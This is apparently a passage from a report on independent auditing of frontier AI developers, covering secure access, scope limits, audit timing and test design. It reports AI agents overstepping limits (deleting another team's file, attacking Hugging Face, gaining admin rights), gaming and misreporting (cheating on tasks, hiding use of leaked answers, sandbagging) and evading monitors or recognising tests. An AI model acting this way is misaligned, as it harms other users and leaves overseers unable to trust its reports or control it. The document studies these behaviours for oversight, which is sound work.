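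Some later evidence shows how much testers can learn from outside. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on its safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan had asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

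| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Gemini 4 models come from the tracker, and those for the other three come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Tests like these measure what an agent does, so the tester doesn't need its weights. Yet the differences are large enough to change which model a company should buy, and Google's three models differ so much that knowing the developer's name helps little. An auditor embedded at a single company couldn't produce this table, because doing so requires running the same test on every developer's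 models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

The low scores are harder to interpret than the high ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line at the start telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a tester whose tasks look like tests will get a misleadingly low rate and won't be able to tell from the rate alone.

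Outside testing can therefore be enough to fail a model but not to pass one. A buyer who learns that an agent cheated in 62.8% of runs doesn't need to see its weights to decide not to trust it with the accounts. A rate of 0.8% might mean that the agent is honest, that it is good at recognising tests, or that the developer trained it on similar tasks. An auditor would need to examine the model's internals and training to find out which. Casper and colleagues were right that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, but that is no reason for auditors to do less black-box testing.

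Outside testing also provides no evidence on some of the claims that matter most. Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report and extensive other non-public data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. No customer could have reached that view, because it depends on how the models were changing work inside Anthropic.

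Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had covered another part of the same report, using only Anthropic's internal version. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only that version can judge whether an argument follows from the facts in it, but they can't tell whether the company left some facts out. The two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them doesn't measure the value of the extra access.

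Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

### Ways to share secrets safely

The simplest method is a *room at the developer's office*, where the auditor reads the documents and takes nothing away. This protects against copying and against a later break-in at the auditor's office. The main drawback for the auditor is limited time, because all the reading has to fit into the visit. The auditor also can't call a colleague from the room for a second opinion. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, who would read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

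*Company-controlled devices* allow a developer to give the auditor more access. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic took in six METR staff and gave them company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues in the risk department. The devices protect the company by letting it block copying, record what the auditors open and end their access immediately.

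The company could learn from the same records which questions the auditors are asking, well before it has a draft to respond to. A manager who knew that the auditors had spent two days on one training run would have time to prepare an explanation. A sensible contract would let only the security staff, and not the teams under audit, see the device logs. The auditors should also check that they can run their own analysis software on the machines.

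Separate teams inside the auditing organisation limit how far a secret can spread. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR also warns its staff about less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries shown on the screen outside a meeting room, or confirming that METR doesn't have access to something, which lets a listener work out by elimination what it does have access to. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

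These walls matter particularly for an auditor that works with several competitors. But they also mean fewer colleagues can check the work, because an expert who would have spotted a mistake may not be allowed to see the evidence. METR also tells staff not to base comments about developers on non-public information, so the public hears less from the people who know most about them.

A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer puts in the weights and the auditor puts in the test questions. Both approve the program that will run, and only the agreed result comes out. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and AVERI's test of a Google model followed the same idea.

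Unlike the other methods, an enclave protects the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's. This matters because a developer that sees the test questions could train on them, even by accident. But both sides have to approve the program in advance, so the auditor needs new permission to follow up a strange answer. The auditor also has to trust the maker of the chip, and enclaves don't help with meeting minutes or interviews. They suit a narrow claim with a fixed test. An auditor looking for problems that nobody has thought of will do better working on site with a laptop.

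Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise for the auditor any information that is too sensitive to show anyone. This could work for searching millions of conversations between staff and a model, for example. The auditor would then have to test that system, ideally on files with known problems, since it might miss or misreport what the auditor was looking for.

### The developers' case for limits

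Partly for commercial reasons, the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to get only "the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights in particular. Repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible if the method would reveal trade secrets or the developer can't safely share its equipment. Long reviews also take up the time of staff who can explain a training run, and they are usually busy with the next one.

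Other reasons concern safety. A detailed description of a filter helps people who want to get round it, and each extra person with access to the weights gives thieves another target. So the Frontier Model Forum says assessors should prove that they can protect secrets before they receive any. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

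METR's own experience supports the point about security. In August 2026 METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by an AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and obtained an agent's access key to a developer's public models by asking the agent for it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in computing credits.

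METR was slow to notice because its normal workload is so heavy that odd error messages are routine. The developer had also given METR free credits, so it received no bill and no spending limit applied. The researcher had no access to sensitive data.

The second incident came closer to exposing sensitive data. In May, hackers who may have been after access to frontier models used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally left its unpublished evaluation data open to queries through a public website. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but some output from restricted models had got into it by mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed the website in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw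 or read anything private.

METR took most of its public services offline during the attack, and has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It deserves credit for publishing all this. But METR is one of the most experienced organisations in the field and has a recognised security certificate, and it still had two near misses in three months. An auditor that holds secrets from four competing developers is an attractive target, and each new client makes it more attractive.

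In reply, Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely give financial auditors, potential buyers, hired hackers and product-testing laboratories access to sensitive information under controlled terms. Frontier developers do this too. About 50,000 people have access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, so six people from METR with company laptops add little exposure.

The METR incidents are also a better argument for restricting where auditors work than for restricting what they see. Both began on computers outside the developers' control. If the restricted output had stayed in the developers' own systems, the hole in METR's website would not have exposed any of it. The fear of theft can justify refusing to let an auditor take away a copy of the weights, which very few audits require, but it can't justify withholding meeting minutes, because reading them in a supervised room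 creates no new route to the weights.

"Minimum necessary" is a fair principle as long as the auditor decides what is necessary. A developer making that decision will tend to leave out whatever is embarrassing, quite possibly without intending to. The Frontier Model Forum was describing assessments that developers choose to commission, and its report expressly excludes broader AI auditing and legal compliance checks. At least one member, Anthropic, has since gone further, with an arrangement that gives METR something much closer to an employee's access than to a minimum. According to IT之家, OpenAI had announced no comparable plan by mid-October.

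### When the developer refuses

Financial auditors have long had rules for when a client withholds information, a situation they call a limitation of scope. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, the auditor first asks the client to lift the limitation. If the client refuses, the auditor informs the people who oversee management, usually the board, and looks for alternative evidence.

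If the auditor cannot get adequate evidence another way, the conclusion depends on how much the missing material could affect the accounts. When the possible effect is serious but confined to one area, the auditor gives a *qualified* opinion, saying that the accounts are fair except for possible errors in that area. When the possible effect is serious and could run through the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives no opinion, which is called a *disclaimer*, or resigns where the law allows it. The auditor gives an *adverse* opinion when the evidence is available and shows that the accounts are wrong. A related standard, ISA 210, requires auditors to turn down a job if the client's limits on their work would clearly lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires the audit.

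The same rules fit AI audits well. For example, an auditor might be checking the claim that OpenAI ran filters against cyber misuse on every route to Astra. If the company refused to open the contractors' platform, the auditor could report that the filters ran on every route except that one, which it had not been able to examine. If the company refused to hand over its network and billing records, the auditor could not know how many routes there were. It should then issue a disclaimer, even if the filters passed every test on the routes it did see.

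A developer may refuse to disclose something because a contract or a security rule forbids it, so a refusal doesn't prove that it is hiding a fault. The auditor should record the reason and ask whether one of the safer methods of access would resolve the problem. If none would, the auditor should examine the rest of the evidence more sceptically. A company that worries about leaks should be willing to show a document in its own building, so if it refuses that too, its main concern is probably something else.

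In finance, a disclaimer has consequences. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, does not accept accounts that carry one from listed companies. No comparable body turns away an AI developer whose voluntary audit ends in a disclaimer, so the developer may face no consequences for refusing the auditor's requests, especially if the audit is then dropped without public notice, as the terms of METR's pilot with four companies allowed. The contract should therefore let the auditor publish, even if the developer objects, that the audit began, what the auditor requested but didn't receive, and which conclusions it could not reach as a result.

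### Minimum disclosures at each stage

An auditor aiming for assurance level 2 should ask for at least the following. If an item is missing, the auditor should treat the gap as a limitation of scope.

| Stage | What the developer should open | What the auditor can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A list of training runs with the chip-hours for each, and the total from the hardware records; sources of the data and what the developer filtered out; a list of saved checkpoints and who can reach them | Whether the list of models is complete; whether harmful material went in; who could steal the weights |
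| Post-training | Descriptions of the practice tasks and graders; samples of transcripts with the full reasoning text, chosen by the auditor; reports of agents that cheated or left their sandbox; queries to several checkpoints | Where unwanted behaviour came from and whether training is still rewarding it |
| Internal deployment | A list of models in use, with their permissions and the staff who use them; what the monitors cover and how they did under attack; all incident reports; private interviews with staff whom the auditor picks | Whether practice matches policy; whether a short list of incidents means few problems or poor monitoring |
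| Release | The release version, with safeguards on and off; fine-tuning and supervised study of the internals where outputs can't settle the question; all the developer's test results, including discarded runs; dated thresholds and approvals | What the model can do if safeguards fail; whether the company chose its results or moved its thresholds |
| Updates | A dated record of changes to weights, instructions, filters and tools; every exemption from the safeguards; the live settings; new reports of misuse | Whether the system the auditor tested is still the one people are using |

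## When to audit, and when a finding expires

Even an auditor who received everything in that table would describe the company only as it stood on one date. The auditor therefore has to plan when to look and tell readers how long each conclusion will hold.

### Periodic, triggered and continuous checks

Brundage and colleagues suggest timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so they propose a deep *periodic review* once or twice a year. This schedule leaves time to interview staff and compare months of decisions with the written policy.

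A *triggered review* follows a large training run, a model's first internal use, a release or an incident. METR argues that developers should test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. The contract should define each trigger by something the logs record, such as 50 employees having access, because a company can call almost any amount of internal use a "pilot".

*Continuous monitoring* suits settings and behaviour that can change in a day. Software compares the live settings with the ones the auditor examined, sends test prompts through each route to the model, and raises an alert when something differs. A daily test prompt that the filters should have blocked would have revealed the missing filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms within a day, but only if someone had put the platforms on the list of routes. The periodic review should therefore check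 for routes missing from the list.

### Release audits and company audits

An audit tied to a release is relevant to a decision the company is about to make. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, using the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning text. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

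METR had less evidence for that conclusion than it wanted. It had tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and relied partly on test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It also warned that later models might get better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. Checking for that requires deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

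Audits of the company at fixed intervals can cover models that are never released. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for periodic assessments of each company "as an entity", rather than of a single model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so an audit triggered only by a release would have missed it.

A fixed schedule also makes it harder for a company to time its work around an audit. With a release audit, the company can choose which checkpoint to submit and can add a risky tool the week after. It could still postpone awkward work until a periodic audit ends, so the auditors should examine the whole period since their last visit, as financial auditors do with annual accounts.

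When audits happen at fixed intervals, incidents can occur between them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists company-level exercises in February to March and August to October 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, between the two. Reviews of company documents can also lag. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, after it had evaluated a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

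A developer needs both periodic audits and release audits. If the periodic audit has covered governance and security, the release audit can focus on the new model and whatever else has changed.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

The July attack on Hugging Face triggered an unusually well-documented review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, got their evidence.

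The attack had wound down by 13 July, and on 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigators planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more and, late on the last day, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

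On a second visit, the investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking random messages from the board and searching for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they found the author of three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For a third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple text search. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had sent them, and six more to an agent in the set.

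If the review had ended after two days as planned, it would have missed most of the activity. The agreement for a triggered review should therefore specify a test for whether the data is complete, and the review should continue until the data passes.

METR had nearly complete records, so it could establish which models took part, in what order the agents acted, and that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task and continued anyway. It could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered the records, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the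 attack. METR caught several errors in this analysis and expected there were more.

The report appeared on 26 August, two days before OpenAI restarted its largest training runs. That was early enough to inform the restart, but the agreed scope left out OpenAI's planned fixes and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

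A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested a legal duty to submit to investigation when an incident passes a set severity. METR valued being invited early, while OpenAI's own inquiry was still running, but OpenAI chose whether to invite anyone. A standing contract with a severity threshold would remove that choice and let investigators secure the records on the first day.

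### Twelve months of one model

Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron, and an auditor has a standing contract that includes company reviews in months 6 and 12.

| Month and event | What the auditor checks | What the developer must save at the time | Which earlier findings lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: training starts | Forecast of dangerous abilities; who can reach the weights | Dated forecast and thresholds; raw records of chip use; list of training data | That the company's list of models is complete |
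| 3: midway checkpoint | Quick tests for dangerous abilities | The checkpoint; full test transcripts | None |
| 4: reinforcement learning starts | Practice tasks and graders; sample transcripts | Every version of the graders; reasoning text; the time of each agent action | Month 3 results, except as a rough minimum |
| 5: first internal use | Dangerous abilities, before access widens; agents' permissions; monitors | Access lists; agent logs, in a store that agents can't reach | Findings on internal risk that assumed a weaker model |
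| 6: first company review | Governance, security and the decisions of month 5 | Minutes, drafts and approvals | The previous company review |
| 7: release, after 20 business days of tests | The release version, with safeguards on and off | Released weights and settings; all test runs, including discarded ones | Tests of earlier checkpoints |
| 8: first update, new wording in the standing instructions | Automated repeat of the main tests | Old and new instructions; scores | None, if scores stay within an agreed range |
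| 9: an agent leaves its sandbox | Triggered review | Copies of logs and affected machines, before repairs | Findings on isolation and monitoring |
| 10: second update, a browser and the power to make payments | Misuse and agent behaviour with the new tools | Permissions and settings before and after | Findings on the system; those on the bare model stand |
| 12: third update, more reinforcement learning; second company review | The new weights; the company's conduct since month 6 | New checkpoint, graders and transcripts | All findings on the model and system; the month 6 review |

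A developer can rerun a test on a saved checkpoint years later, but it can't recover logs it didn't keep. METR's transcripts of the July incident showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly reconstruct those times with the time and computing power it had, so METR had to estimate them. Thresholds are also hard to reconstruct later, because a manager asked in month 12 what result would have worried her in month 1 already knows the results.

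Repairs can also destroy evidence. On 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replaced software that its agents had been abusing, which erased the messages from an earlier board. Replacing the software was reasonable, but an auditor would want a copy of the messages first.

### What counts as a material change

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the conditions attached to each finding specify the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the model. Under what they call live certification, a *material change*, one big enough to put the conclusion in doubt, automatically downgrades the finding until someone reviews it. A fixed expiry date is a simpler alternative.

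In March 2026, METR (2026) attached a condition of this kind to its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR limited the review to two dated versions of the report and promised an update if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Its June summary on GPT-5.6 Sol has no such condition. OpenAI later reassessed biological, cyber and self-improvement risks in its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, and readers can't tell from METR's summary whether its conclusions still apply.

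Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new audit. One possible trigger is added training compute, which has the advantage that the auditor can learn of it before the run starts. But it is a crude guide to risk, because fine-tuning away a model's safety training may take very little compute.

*A jump in capability* is closer to what people worry about. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest that queries and minimal information may be enough for a minor update. They would add access to some internals for a significant jump, and to all of them for a step change. But measuring the jump requires testing the model, and different tests may give different results. Under a rule requiring a new audit whenever the time horizon doubled, whether GPT-5.6 Sol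 needed one would have depended on how METR counted cheating.

Comparing a new model with one already assessed avoids some of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This is a reasonable shortcut for dangerous abilities, provided the new model isn't better at any one of them. It doesn't work for behaviour, because a weaker model can be less honest. Anthropic reported on alignment separately.

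*New tools* and *removed safeguards* are easier to spot, because both are recorded in the system's settings. Neither changes the weights, so a rule based on compute or on tests of the model alone would miss them. Yet a model that gains the ability to make payments can do new kinds of harm, and any finding about a filter stops applying once the filter is switched off.

Until there is a standard, auditors could combine these. Removing a safeguard, or adding a tool that lets the model act on the outside world, would suspend the findings affected by that change. New weights would trigger the automated tests, and a large change in the scores or in training compute would trigger a full audit. The auditor should measure change from the last version it audited, because otherwise a developer could make ten small updates without reaching the threshold. The automated tests also need to be large, because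 with 400 new attacks each time, a fall in a filter's success rate from 95% to 93% could easily be chance.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against overreacting to small changes. If every reworded instruction invalidated the whole audit, frontier developers would almost never have a valid one.

### How long testers get before a release

Developers can object that audits on this scale would slow their releases. So far, outside testers have mostly had to work in whatever time the developer left them. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures with help from an AI model and spot-checked them.

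| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
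| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers don't disclose how long outside testers get access, so the published figures may not be typical. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records one developer whose longest continuous access for an outside tester was between two and three weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that by July 2026 some testers were getting days of access instead of the weeks they used to get, often through a single shared connection with a usage cap.

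Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The UK institute had three business days to test Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research also had access to the model but gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer window lets testers design new tests and repeat the ones that went wrong, but it takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with the release schedule.

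Governments can prevent pre-release audits altogether. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release. It reversed that request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the *Telegraph*.

METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and delivered preliminary results six days before it, which suggests that a longer window is practical. But at 20 business days per release, a developer that released a model every month would need 240 business days of testing a year, nearly all of one team's working time. It makes sense to reserve the full 20 days for material changes and give minor updates an automated retest.

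The objection that pre-release audits come too late is harder to answer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help but don't solve the problem, because it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so auditors working during training should inspect the test environment before running anything dangerous in it.

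## Testing the model and the developer's own results

Before running tests, the auditor should decide how it will interpret each possible result, because one set of runs can often support several conclusions.

### Setting the pass marks first

METR got its two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, about 11 hours and more than 270 hours, by counting the same runs in different ways. When METR left out the runs in which the model cheated, the estimate was 71 hours. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because leaving out those runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks. If a safety policy had set a limit of 50 hours, whether the model passed would have depended on the counting rule.

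The auditor should therefore write a plan before the first run, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. For each claim, the plan should state the test, the number of runs, the pass mark, and the rules for crashes, refusals and cheating. It should also set a budget for elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. The auditor should deposit a dated copy with someone other than the developer. The auditor can still follow up surprises, as long as it labels those tests as unplanned. It should also report every test it ran, because if 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a clean result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have one.

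How a developer scores refusals can determine whether a model crosses a warning threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. Experts' consensus score was 80%, which OpenAI used as its warning threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper estimate, which is sensible because someone who stole the weights could probably train the refusals away.

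### Rerunning a sample of the developer's tests

A frontier developer may report dozens of evaluations, and an auditor rarely has time to repeat them all. Suppose there are 40, and four contain a serious error. An auditor who picks ten at random has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. The auditor should also rerun the few evaluations on which the release decision depends.

For each evaluation in the sample, the auditor needs the questions, code, settings and raw outputs. Regrading the stored outputs takes little effort and exposes faulty grading. The auditor then confirms that it has the model the developer deployed, reruns the evaluation, and asks the developer to explain any difference in results too large to be chance.

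Honest mistakes are common enough to justify rerunning a developer's tests. OpenAI misconfigured its original runs of HealthBench, a test of health advice, and revised Astra's scores 19 days after publishing the system card. A rerun would probably have caught the mistake, but it would not have shown whether HealthBench is a good test, because a bad test gives misleading results even when it is run correctly.

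### Private tests and attacks on the safeguards

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, which requires some tests the developer has never seen. Astra attacked none of the decoy targets in OpenAI's own test, though OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted services in unusually hard hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute wrote a new test of similar behaviour, a simulated hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source projects. When the institute's instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

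Two tests of much the same weakness gave failure rates of 0% and 12%, and a change to the instructions cut the second to 0.4%. A developer who published only the first result would mislead readers without saying anything false. An auditor's own tests could mislead in the same way, so the auditor should vary their wording.

Comparisons between models also need care. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra refused trick prompts more often than earlier models did. But OpenAI had generated those prompts with attack programs instructed to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse. As a useful precaution, OpenAI drew half the prompts in these tests from an attack program it had not used in training.

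Real attackers can change tactics after a refusal, so the auditor should test with people and programs that adapt instead of relying on a fixed list of prompts. The auditor should also report how often attacks succeed within a given number of attempts. Gray Swan reported success this way for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file try to hijack an agent. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The auditor should attack the bare model and the complete system separately.

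### Comparing tests with real use

OpenAI tried to make its testing more realistic by replaying 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had two models, Astra and Sol, each write a new last turn while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's.

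OpenAI also checked whether the replays were convincing. A judge model compared each of Astra's replays with the original and picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

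This is better evidence than invented scenarios, though it covers only coding by OpenAI's staff. The monitor is a bigger concern because it judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Part of the improvement could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. An auditor could check this by having people read a sample of the actions without the reasoning.

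Real use can also reveal what the tests missed. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR noted mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and said it was more confident of this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor working before release doesn't have that evidence and should allow for that.

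### How test results mislead

*Weak elicitation* makes a model look less able than it is. The usual sign is a score that keeps rising as the auditor allows more attempts, more computing time or better tools. Anthropic had a version of this problem when it used older models to check its training tasks for loopholes. They missed some that Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, but with fewer safeguards) later found. Anthropic has since got weaker models to find more of these loopholes by giving them much more computing time and better instructions.

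*Leaked test items* have the opposite effect. A model that has seen the answers will do worse when the auditor rewords the questions or writes new ones of equal difficulty. pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* summarises a case in which Anthropic reported tracing 11 answers to published test materials, on a test of 1,266 questions that require finding obscure facts online. That is too few to distort the score much, but in two runs the model worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. Auditors can't count on a model to say when it has used leaked answers. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks with solutions accidentally left among the files, the model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

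A test may also *measure something other than what its name suggests*. OpenAI measured how easily a monitor could catch misbehaviour from a model's actions alone. One task instructed the models to secretly leak confidential figures. Astra scored as easier to monitor than Sol, but only because it hid the figures more clumsily. Someone who saw only the score could have mistaken that for openness. Auditors can find such problems by reading transcripts of passes as well as failures, and by checking whether two tests of the same trait agree.

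GPT-5 sometimes *sandbagged*, or deliberately underperformed, so that nobody would remove its abilities, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. OpenAI tested whether it could catch sandbagging by instructing the models Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models' scores dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly.

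The models in these experiments were told to sandbag, so the results show that Astra can do so without being caught, but not whether it does so without being told. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that it already sandbags on safety tasks it dislikes. Anthropic looked for sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 in 800 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests and found no real sign of it. But this is fairly weak evidence, because a model graded those transcripts and Astra evaded a similar check when told to. Low ability is hard to fake consistently, so an auditor should also look for signs such as more errors on easy questions than on hard ones, or a score that jumps after a little fine-tuning. Researchers have tested some detection methods on models they deliberately made sandbag.

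### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, could undermine almost every test of behaviour. The most common way to measure it is to count how often the model's reasoning mentions that it might be in a test.

| Model | Share of runs in which the model voiced awareness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Up to a third, in Apollo Research's tests for scheming | Li and colleagues |
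| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Rose from 20% to 80% over training | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 27.7%, in Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 41.1% in the same tests at the same reasoning effort; 50.6% at maximum effort | OpenAI |

The first two rows come from the survey of earlier work in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The testers used different scenarios and counting methods, so only the GPT-5.5 and Astra figures are directly comparable.

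Evaluators have already had to discount results because models may have recognised that they were being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out evaluation awareness as part of the reason for Sonnet 4.5's low deception rate. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognised the scenarios. Apollo had three days of access to Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

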